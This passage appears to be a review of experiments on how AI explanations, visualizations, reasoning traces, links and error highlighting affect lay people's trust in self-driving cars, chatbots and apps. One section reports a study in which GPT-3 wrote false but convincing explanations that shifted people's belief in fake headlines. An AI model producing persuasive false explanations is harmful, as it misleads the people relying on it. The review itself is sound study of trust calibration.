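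In a slightly larger experiment, the form of the display did matter. For *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) showed 32 people five videos of the same simulated drive through a city. One video had no display. In the other four, the car coloured the objects it had detected, either on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard or on the windscreen. Each type of display had two versions, one that coloured only moving objects and one that also coloured road signs.

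The comparison between tablet and windscreen is the most informative because both showed the same detections. Passengers found the tablet more demanding, since they had to match its shapes to the street outside, and they trusted the car less when using it. With road signs included, average trust was 4.65 for the tablet and 5.17 for the windscreen, compared with 4.29 for no display. The fluency theory predicts this result, but a glowing windscreen also looks more advanced than a tablet, so passengers may have been responding to the technology. Each person also saw all five versions, which made the contrast obvious.

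Self-rated awareness was higher with the full windscreen display (19.6) than with no display (16.3). The difference in trust between these two conditions was just short of statistical significance. The researchers also tested the windscreen display with 41 people, using footage of a real drive. In a later article, they say this work showed that the display raised awareness and improved ratings of the car's ability to recognise things, but did not increase trust.

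*Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), an earlier study, reports a contrasting result. It gave drivers of a partly automated car a second task and varied how much help they had in keeping track of the road. Drivers with more awareness trusted the automation more and did better on the second task. They had a practical reason to care because they had to decide whether they could safely attend to something else. People watching a video of a drive don't make that decision, so they may feel better informed without changing their opinion of the car.

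### Detection, prediction and planning

Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, compared visualizations of what a car detects, predicts and plans. They filmed a drive through the German city of Ulm from the passenger seat and made eight versions of the video, one for each combination of the three visualizations, including none. Each of 216 people saw one version. The detection visualization coloured people and cyclists red, vehicles blue and road signs yellow. The prediction visualization used a coloured circle above each pedestrian to show whether the car expected them to cross, and arrows to show where it expected other vehicles to go. The planning visualization used similar arrows in front of the car to show its own plan.

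People liked the predictions least. Those who disliked a display also judged the car to be less capable, although the drive was identical in every version. This is close to a direct link between a poor display and low perceived reliability, but the researchers controlled only which display people saw, not whether they liked it. Someone who is sceptical about self-driving cars may criticise both the graphics and the driving.

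Some of the lost confidence could also be a reasonable reaction to uncertainty, as with the rain forecasts that showed several outcomes. A circle that changes colour above a pedestrian reminds the passenger that the car's prediction of that person's intentions is a guess. Colley and colleagues thought that, overall, people trusted the car too much.

*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) reports two further experiments, with 280 and 238 people. Showing the car's own planned path increased trust, and showing other road users' predicted paths made people feel safer. In its review of earlier research, *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports the same benefit for the planned path, but also reports that other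 road users' predicted paths increased mental load.

A planned path is a single line, and the passenger can check it within seconds by seeing whether the car follows it. Predictions about a dozen other road users take more effort to read, and passengers can't check most of them. This could explain why the planned path affects trust more consistently, though no experiment has separated the effect of being easy to read from that of being easy to check.

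Displays of the car's uncertainty have had mixed effects on drivers' trust. Colley and colleagues describe two experiments from 2013. In one, Beller and colleagues showed drivers a simple face-like symbol when the automation reached its limits, and trust rose. In the other, Helldin and colleagues used bars to show how well the car could cope, and trust fell. In both experiments, drivers were quicker to take over when they needed to. Measuring trust alone would have made only the first display look successful, even though both helped drivers respond.

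### A large rise in trust, with five people missing

*What's Happening* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most striking results in this field, although its design is one of the weakest. It tested a system that combined a bird's-eye view of the traffic, a map, text, and spoken explanations from the language model GPT-4. Twenty volunteers rode in a simulated self-driving car without the system, then with it at least a day later. One dropped out, leaving 19. The share who rated their trust at 3 or below out of 5 fell from 47.4 percent without the system to 14.2 percent with it.

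The percentages imply that the two groups differed in size. The figures from the first session are all multiples of one-nineteenth, such as 47.4 percent for 9 people out of 19. Those from the second are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so it seems that only 14 people answered, two of whom gave a low rating. If the five missing people had also given low ratings, the total would have been 7 out of 19, or 37 percent, and most of the improvement would disappear. Nobody knows how they would have answered, but people who dislike a system may be less likely to fill in a form about it.

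The study also had no control group that rode twice without the explanations. By the second session, participants had completed three simulated trips, including one in which a pedestrian stepped out unexpectedly, and that experience alone might have reassured them. Luo and colleagues had also selected people who were comfortable with self-driving cars, and recruited some of them at lectures on the subject, so the results are weak evidence about nervous passengers.

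Participants' trust rose for one part of the display and fell for another. In rain and snow, the share who trusted the spoken explanations rose from 68 to 93 percent, while the share who trusted the bird's-eye view fell from 74 to 50 percent. The first ratings were expectations, because participants had not yet used either feature. Perhaps they had expected the bird's-eye view to help in bad weather and were disappointed. The 50 percent figure represents seven of 14 answers, so the drop may not be real, but it is a reason to measure trust in each part of a combined display separately.

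### Checking the words against the picture

When an output combines text and pictures, viewers may be able to check one against the other, which they cannot do with a bare verdict. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) tested this with five driving scenes and an older model that answers questions about images. For each scene, they asked the model one sensible question about what the car was doing and one with a false premise, such as why the car was turning right when it was going straight.

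The model gave wrong answers to the misleading questions, and the twenty participants correctly rejected them in 97 of 100 judgements. The researchers considered the model's answers to the sensible questions reasonable, but participants were less sure about these and accepted them in 78 of 100 judgements.

Participants in the used-car experiment, by comparison, overrode wrong advice less than half the time. But the driving task was much easier because the researchers told people what the car was actually doing. If the car was going straight, anyone could see that an explanation of a right turn was wrong. People can't check a photograph in the same way to see whether a price is €2,000 too high. Combining words and pictures may therefore help people catch errors mainly when the picture contains the answer.

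Afterwards, 17 of the 20 participants said that wrong explanations would affect how safe they felt, and 14 said that regular wrong answers might make them stop using the car. These were predictions about their own behaviour, and people who are already sitting in a car may be slower to stop using it.

*UniDrive* (Gao, Li and colleagues, June 2026) had 25 licensed drivers compare explanations from two AI systems for 30 difficult scenes. The researchers' own system describes the main hazard in words and draws a box around it. Drivers chose its explanations as more trustworthy 82 percent of the time and the other system's 13 percent, and had no preference in the remaining cases.

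The preferred system was also more accurate, so this result doesn't show that boxes and richer text make people trust a system more than it deserves. Its boxes matched the true hazard much better, and drivers rated its descriptions as more accurate in 77 percent of comparisons. Drivers may have preferred it for its accuracy. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give drivers equally accurate outputs with and without boxes.

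The system's mistakes could provide a harder test. In one scene, it drew a box around a parked vehicle and advised the driver to pass, although a pedestrian, smaller than the vehicle, was walking in the lane ahead. The text and the box agreed, and both described a vehicle that was there, so a viewer who checked only whether the words matched the box would find nothing wrong.

### Predicting what a multi-modal model will answer

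In 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether viewers could predict what a system would do, which none of the driving experiments did. They used three older models. One answered questions about pictures, one guessed a film's genre from its poster and plot summary, and one judged whether a speaker in a video was expressing a positive or negative sentiment. Fifteen people, in five groups of three, looked at visual explanations of 20 cases for each model and predicted its answers. Each group after the first saw everything the previous group saw, plus one more kind of information.

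| Information added for each group | Picture questions | Film genre | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of each part of the text, image or sound | 55% | 50% | 72% |
| Links between the modalities, such as a word and a region of the image | 65% | 54% | 77% |
| What activated the model's most important internal features in this case | 62% | 57% | 78% |
| Other examples that activated the same features | 72% | 62% | 100% |
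| How much each feature counted towards the answer | 82% | 65% | 100% |

Random guessing would be right half the time for sentiment and about a tenth of the time for genre. People generally predicted better with more information, even though the fullest display ran to several pages of highlighted images and text. The largest gains for picture questions and sentiment came with the last two additions, similar cases and the weight of each feature. Highlighting the important parts of the input helped much less on its own.

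The groups were far too small to establish the size of these gains. On the picture questions, participants made 33 correct predictions out of 60 with the plainest display and 49 out of 60 with the fullest. Each total came from three people, so one unusually careful participant could change a group's average considerably.

These were not lay viewers either, since all had or were studying for a science or engineering degree and knew the basics of machine learning. An instructor taught them to read each visualisation, and they spent about 35 hours in total on the task. A loan applicant or a passenger would have none of that help. Liang and colleagues expect that, beyond some point, extra information would overwhelm people. They also cite a less encouraging result from Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018), who found that the explanations then available did not help people predict the answers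 or failures of a model that answered questions about pictures.

The researchers did not ask participants how reliable they thought the models were, but one case study suggests how understanding could lower trust for a good reason. Three people used the displays to look for faults in the model that answered questions about pictures, and found that it kept getting colours wrong, especially blue. When blue was either the right answer or the model's answer, the model was right only 5.5 percent of the time. The researchers traced the fault to widely used software that had swapped the red and blue values in every image.

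## Experiments with chatbot answers

Suppose the loan applicant gives up on the bar chart and asks a chatbot why the bank refused her. She gets three paragraphs and can follow every sentence, but they would probably be just as easy to follow if they were wrong.

As with charts, ease of reading is evidence of reliability only if right answers tend to be easier to read than wrong ones, but language models write both fluently.

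Readers seem to find right and wrong answers equally convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people in the United States eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented chatbot called Theta answered half of them correctly, in text taken from real chatbots. When Theta's answer came with supporting details, people rated its justification at 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong.

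Nearly all chatbot answers are readable, so researchers have varied other features, such as length, links and the model's reasoning. Any of these could make people accept more answers without helping them tell which are correct, much as the richest display did in the used-car experiment. A warning, by contrast, could make people doubt correct and incorrect answers alike.

### Longer answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all of which are now old models. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

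The researchers measured how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones by how often they thought a randomly chosen right answer was more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. They did so about 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the answers' reliability that readers could not get from the text.

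In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest were single sentences such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with one-sentence explanations, and least confident in answers with no explanation. But the extra length did not help them judge the answers. They favoured the right answer 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with one-sentence explanations, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference. Both figures are low partly because the researchers had made the models write "I am sure" or "I am not sure" regardless of the models' actual confidence.

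Most of these participants knew too little about the subjects to find mistakes that an expert might have found in the longer explanations. Lay viewers are usually in the same position when they ask a chatbot a question.

### Links to sources

A link lets readers check an answer, but it may also lead people who never open it to trust the answer more. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment from early 2024 that looked for this second effect. The researchers showed 4,927 Americans nine answers from Google's AI search summaries, on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Some people saw the answers with links and others saw the same text without them. Everyone rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

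Links raised trust by 0.09 points. In the main analysis, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 0.1 percent of the time, but that analysis treats nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. When Li and Aral checked the result by repeatedly reshuffling people among the groups, the figure was 3 percent. The same check also undermines their finding that people trust AI answers less than ordinary search results. That difference was 0.04 points, and one that large would occur by chance about 27 percent of the time.

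For some answers, the researchers replaced one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one, and trust barely changed. Links can therefore raise trust even when one of them is bad. This result is limited because the answer's text stayed the same and the other links still worked. People also averaged only about a third of a click more on pages with links than on pages without, so few can have opened the bad link. The experiment did not test whether links make people believe false statements. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also reports that citations increased people's trust in chatbot answers.

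Li and Aral also told some people what percentage of users had found such answers helpful, using made-up numbers. Low percentages reduced trust by 0.21 points compared with high ones, a larger effect than that of links.

Kim and colleagues varied both whether the answer was right and whether it had links, so their experiment is a better test of whether links help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Answers from the chatbot, called Theta, came with supporting details, three links, both or neither. The last column is the average of people's accuracy on right answers and their accuracy on wrong ones.

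| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Supporting details | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Supporting details and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without supporting details or links, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding supporting details increased agreement with both. Adding links alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a designer would want.

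These links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37 percent of the time. People who had links but ignored them were correct 24 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent when there were no links. Opening a link probably helped, but the people who chose to open one may have been more careful to begin with.

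Links also made wrong answers seem better justified. When a wrong answer had no supporting details, people rated its justification at 3.90 with links and 2.81 without, but they agreed with the answer less often when it had links. A researcher who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that links mislead people.

### The model's reasoning

The chain-of-thought a model writes before answering is also called a reasoning trace. Companies often show users a summary of it instead. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared how well people could follow such texts with how much the texts helped other models learn.

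The researchers split 100 people into four groups of 25 and showed each group five questions with answers and one kind of reasoning. Participants then rated statements such as "I understood the reasoning followed by the model" from 1 to 5. On that statement, raw traces from DeepSeek R1 scored 3.46, summaries of those traces scored 4.55, explanations written afterwards scored 4.27, and short, correct traces that a simple program had put together from the facts scored 4.56. People also found the raw traces by far the most mentally demanding.

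Bhambri and colleagues then trained four smaller models on each kind of text. Three of the four were most accurate after training on the raw traces, while the program's traces, which people found easiest to follow, were among the least helpful. The best training text is therefore not necessarily easy for people to read. The benefit was to other models trained on the traces, so the result doesn't imply that an unreadable trace is a sign of a good answer. The researchers did not test people's understanding or trust.

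In May 2026, the same research group published an experiment on trust, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The researchers gave 125 people with a high-school education eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek R1's answers, four of which were right. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve, but familiar enough that an explanation would mean something to them. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

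Each of five groups saw a different display. The last column gives the share of responses in which people said the text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 64.0% |
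| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, compared with people who saw only the answer, people who also saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones. They were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw arguments for and against the answer. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the arguments for and against improve people's judgement.

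With only 25 people in each group, the experiment can't establish that either display helped. Both displays widened the difference by about 15 points compared with the answer alone, but the margin of error on that improvement is roughly plus or minus 19 points, even if each judgement is treated as independent.

The researchers also report a false-trust rate, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The rate was highest for people who saw only the answer (47.3 percent) and lowest for people who saw both sides (40.9 percent), so explanations did not increase false trust by the study's own measure. The rate depends heavily on how often the AI is right. Somebody who accepted every answer in this experiment would have a false-trust rate of 50 percent. If the AI were right nine times out of ten, and people still accepted the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong ones, the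 rate would be between 7 and 9 percent for all five displays.

### How well people knew the problem

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table shows how often they judged the AI's answer correctly, with the false-trust rate in brackets.

| Display | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it with more time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
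| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Arguments for the answer | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who knew the answer did well without any explanation, since they could compare the AI's answer with their own. They did worse when they saw arguments for and against, perhaps because a good argument against a right answer made them doubt it. But few people knew the answers, and the 61.5 percent figure could represent as few as 8 judgements out of 13.

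The right-hand column best matches a lay viewer's situation. In that column, the reasoning trace had the highest accuracy and the lowest false-trust rate, although Palod and colleagues recommend the arguments for and against for people who are unsure. Those arguments gave the best results only among people who thought they might solve the problem. The differences between the explanations are small in both groups, and people who couldn't solve the problem reached at most 59 percent accuracy with any display, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

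The helpfulness ratings were closely related to trust. When people said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent when they said it hadn't. For summaries, the figures were 77 and 25 percent.

Being able to follow the trace was not a good sign that the answer was right, though. The reported percentages imply that about 45 percent of the answers were wrong when people found the trace helpful, and about 56 percent when they didn't. A confusing trace was therefore at best a weak sign that the answer was wrong, but people treated it as a strong one. People rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

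When people saw both sides of the argument, the link between finding the text helpful and accepting the answer was much weaker. They accepted 60 percent of answers when they found the text helpful and 51 percent when they didn't. A text that includes objections may let people feel that they understand an answer without making them believe it.

### Good explanations of false claims

An explanation can also be fluent, relevant and false. The empty reasons in earlier experiments only repeated the decision, whereas a language model can supply reasons with real content. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested such reasons at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 people to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). People then saw an AI system's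 verdict and could change their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an older model.

A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively, or by nearly half in each case.

Danry and colleagues also found that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because false explanations had more room to change the ratings. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards "definitely true" but three towards "definitely false".

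The experiment measured belief in the headlines, which is different from thinking the AI system reliable. At the end, participants also answered questions about how much they trusted the system. Wrong verdicts without explanations had more influence on participants who trusted the system more. Adding a false explanation increased the influence, but the increase did not detectably depend on trust, so these explanations may have persuaded people through their content. A viewer could come to believe a particular output without changing her opinion of the system.

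People who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after reading false explanations. The researchers did not test their knowledge, so some may only have thought they knew the topic well.

The logic of an explanation also made some difference. Suppose a false headline says that a town's water is unsafe. "This is true because the water contains a dangerous amount of lead" is a valid explanation, because if the reason is true, the headline must be true. "This is true because the town has old pipes" is invalid, because old pipes can carry safe water. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones, about enough to cancel the extra effect of having an explanation. Validity made no clear difference for true headlines that the AI called false. Checking the logic also can't reveal that a valid explanation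 rests on an invented fact.

### Highlighting possible errors

A display can mark the parts of an answer that may be wrong instead of explaining the answer. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on this. Twelve people used AI answers to complete quizzes about a fictional company's internal documents. The researchers had put errors into most of the answers, and participants could check them against the original documents.

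Each participant used four displays, for 20 answers each, making 960 trials in total. The first display had no highlighting, and the second marked suspicious sentences in a single colour. The third used one colour for claims that contradicted the documents and another for claims the documents didn't support. The fourth also gave a short reason for each mark. GPT-5 both wrote the answers and chose which sentences to mark, so all three highlighted displays marked the same sentences.

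Participants answered 78.1 percent of the quiz questions correctly with no highlighting, 84.4 percent with one colour, 87.5 percent with two colours, and 86.9 percent with two colours and reasons. Highlighting clearly helped, but chance could explain the differences between the three highlighted versions. When participants ranked the displays by usefulness at the end, they still tended to prefer those that showed more information, and the version with reasons ranked highest.

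The reasons may have appealed to participants partly because they saved work. Participants opened the documents about 12 times per 20 answers when they saw only the two colours and 9 times when they also saw reasons, although the evidence for this difference is weak. Several said that the reasons reduced their effort or let them answer immediately.

Twelve people are far too few to show what lay viewers in general would prefer, even though each completed 80 trials. Some of them also worked for the organisation that ran the study. Usefulness also differs from perceived reliability, since a person may find highlighting useful because it shows her that the chatbot is unreliable. Participants rated their trust separately, but those ratings did not clearly differ between displays.

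The benefit also depends on putting the marks in the right places. GPT-5 classified 96.5 percent of the sentences correctly, but the task was easier than it would be in ordinary use because the researchers had planted the errors. In a final round, they reversed the marks on half the answers. Participants got 78.6 percent of the quiz questions right for those answers and 90 percent for the others. Different questions and tiredness could explain part of this gap, but wrong marks may well be worse than no marks.

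### Whether the remedies make trust more accurate

Li and Aral also tested highlighting. They marked supported statements in green and doubtful ones in orange, which lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. A good remedy for false trust makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones, but Li and Aral can't say whether highlighting did this, because they did not ask people to judge which statements were right.

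Some answers had both colours and some had only orange. Li and Aral report that both versions lowered trust, but from their figures, the orange-only version appears to account for nearly all of the drop. Trust was 0.34 points lower with that version than with both colours. If about half the answers had each version, the orange marks alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and the two colours together made almost no difference. Marking supported claims as well as doubtful ones may therefore lower trust only slightly overall.

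Steyvers and colleagues come closer to showing that a warning can improve judgement. People trusted answers less when the model wrote "I am not sure". To estimate what would happen if models wrote this only when their internal probabilities were low, the researchers reanalysed their existing ratings, keeping only those where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy.

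But people's own answers did not become more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the same answer as the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know what to replace it with. The loan applicant would be better off than these participants, since a chatbot's "I am not sure" could prompt her to call the bank.

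Contradictions inside an answer can also make people less likely to agree with it. One of Theta's answers included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also included populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. People agreed with the answer 70 percent of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, and 83 percent of the time when it didn't.

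Only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 right ones did. In this experiment, a contradiction therefore always came with a wrong answer, but most wrong answers had none. Kim and colleagues could not test how people react when a right answer contradicts itself on a minor detail. If people reject those answers too, pointing out contradictions would lower trust in right answers as well as wrong ones.

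Good links have the strongest evidence of the remedies tested here, because Kim and colleagues found that they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. In the exam experiment, people who saw arguments for and against an answer showed a similar pattern. They accepted about 7 percentage points more of the right answers and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, but a group of 25 is too small to establish the effect.

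Which remedy is best may also depend on how good the model is. Both of the 2026 experiments used models that were no longer the newest when the results came out. In the exam experiment, the AI was right half the time, and people judged its answers correctly about 60 percent of the time with either the reasoning trace or the arguments for and against. Suppose a stronger model were right on 90 percent of such problems and people kept the same habits:

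Reasoning trace: 0.9 × 75.0 + 0.1 × 46.0 ≈ 72 percent

Arguments for and against: 0.9 × 67.7 + 0.1 × 53.1 ≈ 66 percent

People would now do better with the trace, because most answers would be right and people who saw the trace accepted more right answers. With the arguments for and against, people would still reject more of the wrong answers, which could matter more if accepting a single wrong answer does serious harm.

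## Interviews and observation of systems in use

Interviewers can ask people why they trust one display more than another, whereas researchers running an experiment usually have to guess. In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking as they use a system, so the researcher hears their doubts as they arise. These methods take a lot of time, so the groups are usually too small to establish how common a reaction is.

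Interviews also miss some reasons altogether. According to the fluency theory, readers mistake ease for truth because they don't notice where the ease came from, so they couldn't report it to an interviewer. But people who admire a display because it baffles them may well know that this is why, and a few have said so.

### Robots that gave numbers as reasons

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to imagine being stranded on another planet, where only robots could fetch their food from across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The participants watched videos of three robots, each succeeding once and failing once. The robots made the same moves and differed only in the text shown with them. One gave chatty reasons for its moves, another only announced them ("I will move right"), and the third showed unlabelled numbers.

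The numbers were the software's actual estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. The robots' software had learned to make these estimates, and it always picked the move with the highest one. If the estimates were 0.4 for left, 1.3 for right and 0.9 for waiting, the robot would go right. Somebody who saw only "0.4, 1.3, 0.9" would not know what the numbers measured or which move each one belonged to. Even with labels, they could not tell from the numbers why going right was better.

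Eighty-three of the participants were lay viewers, recruited online and screened to exclude anyone who knew about programming or AI. The other 96 were undergraduates on an AI course who had recently taken exams on this kind of learning. Everyone ranked the robots from first to third on five qualities, without ties, and wrote a reason for each ranking.

Some lay participants treated their own confusion as evidence of intelligence. One could not understand the numbers and therefore "deemed it to be intelligent", and another wrote of their "mystery". Others thought that numbers were more precise than words. The AI students more often took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was at work. Many could not yet make sense of the numbers but expected to use them later to find faults. A few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number.

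### Whether the numbers raised trust

These comments are the most direct evidence that an unreadable display can raise trust, but the rankings give them little support. The table compares the robot that showed numbers with the one that announced its moves.

| Quality | Lay participants | AI students |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Announcements ranked higher | Announcements ranked higher |
| Confidence in the robot's ability | Announcements ranked higher | No clear difference |
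| Intelligence | No clear difference | Numbers ranked higher |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | Announcements ranked higher | No clear difference |
| Friendliness | Announcements ranked higher | Announcements ranked higher |

Of the five questions, the one about confidence in the robot's ability comes closest to measuring perceived reliability. Lay participants ranked the numbers below the plain announcements on that question, as the fluency theory predicts. The comments about mystery were about intelligence, and a robot can seem brilliant but undependable. Ehsan and colleagues quote five lay participants who were impressed by numbers they couldn't understand, but say only that "some" of the group reacted this way.

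Lay participants ranked each robot first, second and third for intelligence about equally often. The numbers may have impressed some people and put others off, or people may have seen no difference in intelligence but had to rank the three robots anyway, since all three behaved identically. The experiment had no silent robot for comparison, so it can't show whether the numbers made anyone trust a robot more than they would have with no explanation.

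Ehsan and colleagues conclude that the AI students had more faith in numbers than the lay participants. The students' odds of ranking the numbers higher were about twice the lay group's for confidence in the robot's ability and about 1.5 times the lay group's for intelligence, though the difference for intelligence could be due to chance. But the students were clearly less impressed by the plain announcements.

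Training may explain both this result and Eriksson's, which seem to conflict. In Eriksson's experiment, a meaningless equation impressed people with degrees in the humanities but not people with degrees in science or mathematics. A scientist could see that the equation had nothing to do with the study. The AI students had learned about numbers like the robot's and could reasonably guess that they played a part in its decisions. They were right about that, but wrong if they inferred that the other two robots did not use such numbers.

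*Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) discusses the experiment's results, so the experiment is older than its publication date suggests. That paper also warns that a company could exploit people's faith in numbers by displaying manipulated ones. The rankings suggest that plain sentences would win lay viewers' confidence more effectively than numbers.

### An app that people trust without knowing how it works

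In July and August 2022, researchers interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, a free phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They reported the interviews in two papers. The one about trust, *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), describes people who knew almost nothing about how the app worked but trusted it anyway. Five of the 20 used or studied AI daily and eight more knew at least the basics, so only seven were clearly lay viewers.

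Most users thought, from their own experience, that the app was right nine or ten times out of ten. They also trusted its developer, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, and one user reasoned that an app with so many users must be accurate. Users therefore considered the app reliable although they understood little about the system. One user preferred not to understand it better, saying, "I don't want to ruin the mystique."

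But they didn't believe every identification the app made. They were suspicious when it named a bird that was rare in their area or belonged to a group that even experts find hard to tell apart. Some compared their photograph with the app's reference pictures. Others looked for a bird that the app had identified only by sound, or asked a more experienced birder. One always confirmed an identification made by sound alone before recording the species. Asking these people only whether they trusted the app would not have revealed how often they checked it.

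Three users knew too little about birds to judge the app's accuracy. One said, "As far as I know, it's been perfect," but admitted to not knowing enough to notice mistakes. Two of the three worked with or studied AI, which suggests that people who know about AI still need to know the subject to judge whether an app is accurate.

Even long experience with a system can mislead such a user. One of the app's developers said in 2016 that it was right about 90 percent of the time with good photographs. Suppose an expert and a novice each use it to identify 100 birds, and it gets 10 wrong for each of them. If the expert notices eight of the mistakes and the novice notices one, the expert will think the app was right 92 times and the novice will think it was right 99 times. If it then makes 20 mistakes in the next 100, and both users notice the same share as before, the expert's figure falls to 84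 but the novice's only to 98.

The interviewees were probably more satisfied with the app than its users in general, because people it had disappointed would mostly have stopped using it. The researchers recruited mostly through online birding and technology groups, which may also have brought in unusually keen users.

### What the app's users wanted to see

The companion paper, *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022), reports what the same 20 people wanted the app to explain. Nearly all said they were curious about how it worked, but many wouldn't go to much trouble to find out. They were more interested in getting help with using it. Eight asked for the app to show its confidence, and one said that without a percentage, "I just don't have a gauge of how correct it is". Another wanted the app to mark which part of a recording contained which bird, so that its identifications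 would be easier to check.

The researchers then showed them four kinds of explanation for three real identifications, two of which were wrong. The researchers had made up the explanations because they had no access to the app's model.

A heatmap marked the important parts of the photograph in red. Half the users found it too coarse to be informative, and a common complaint was "It's just highlighting the bird". Another display showed similar photographs from the training data. Users agreed that this one was very easy to understand, but eight of them thought it told them little. Asking users only how easy the display was to understand would not have revealed this.

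A third display listed features such as "long beak", each with a number showing how strongly it counted. Several users liked the features but not the numbers. One, who worked with or studied AI, asked, "Like is 1.7 good?" Kim and colleagues write that users with a strong AI background found all the explanations intuitive, but this user was confused by the numbers and another of the five found the format overwhelming. They don't report anyone admiring the app more because the numbers were obscure. Unlike the people watching the robots, these users had a practical question to answer, and numbers they couldn't interpret didn't help.

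Fourteen users preferred the fourth display, which drew boxes around parts of the bird and matched them to parts of other photographs. They said it resembled the way birders think and teach each other.

Seven people said they would use explanations to decide when to believe the app. They would trust it less, for example, if the heatmap showed that it had relied on something irrelevant in the photograph. They were predicting their own behaviour, though, and the charts in the hiring experiment had the opposite effect. Two of the birders themselves worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would make people more likely to believe it.

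Only people with a strong AI background wanted to use explanations to help the developers improve the app. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanation methods in general have also been useful mostly for helping developers find faults, although the American defence programme that promoted them intended them for end users.

### Trust in whoever built it

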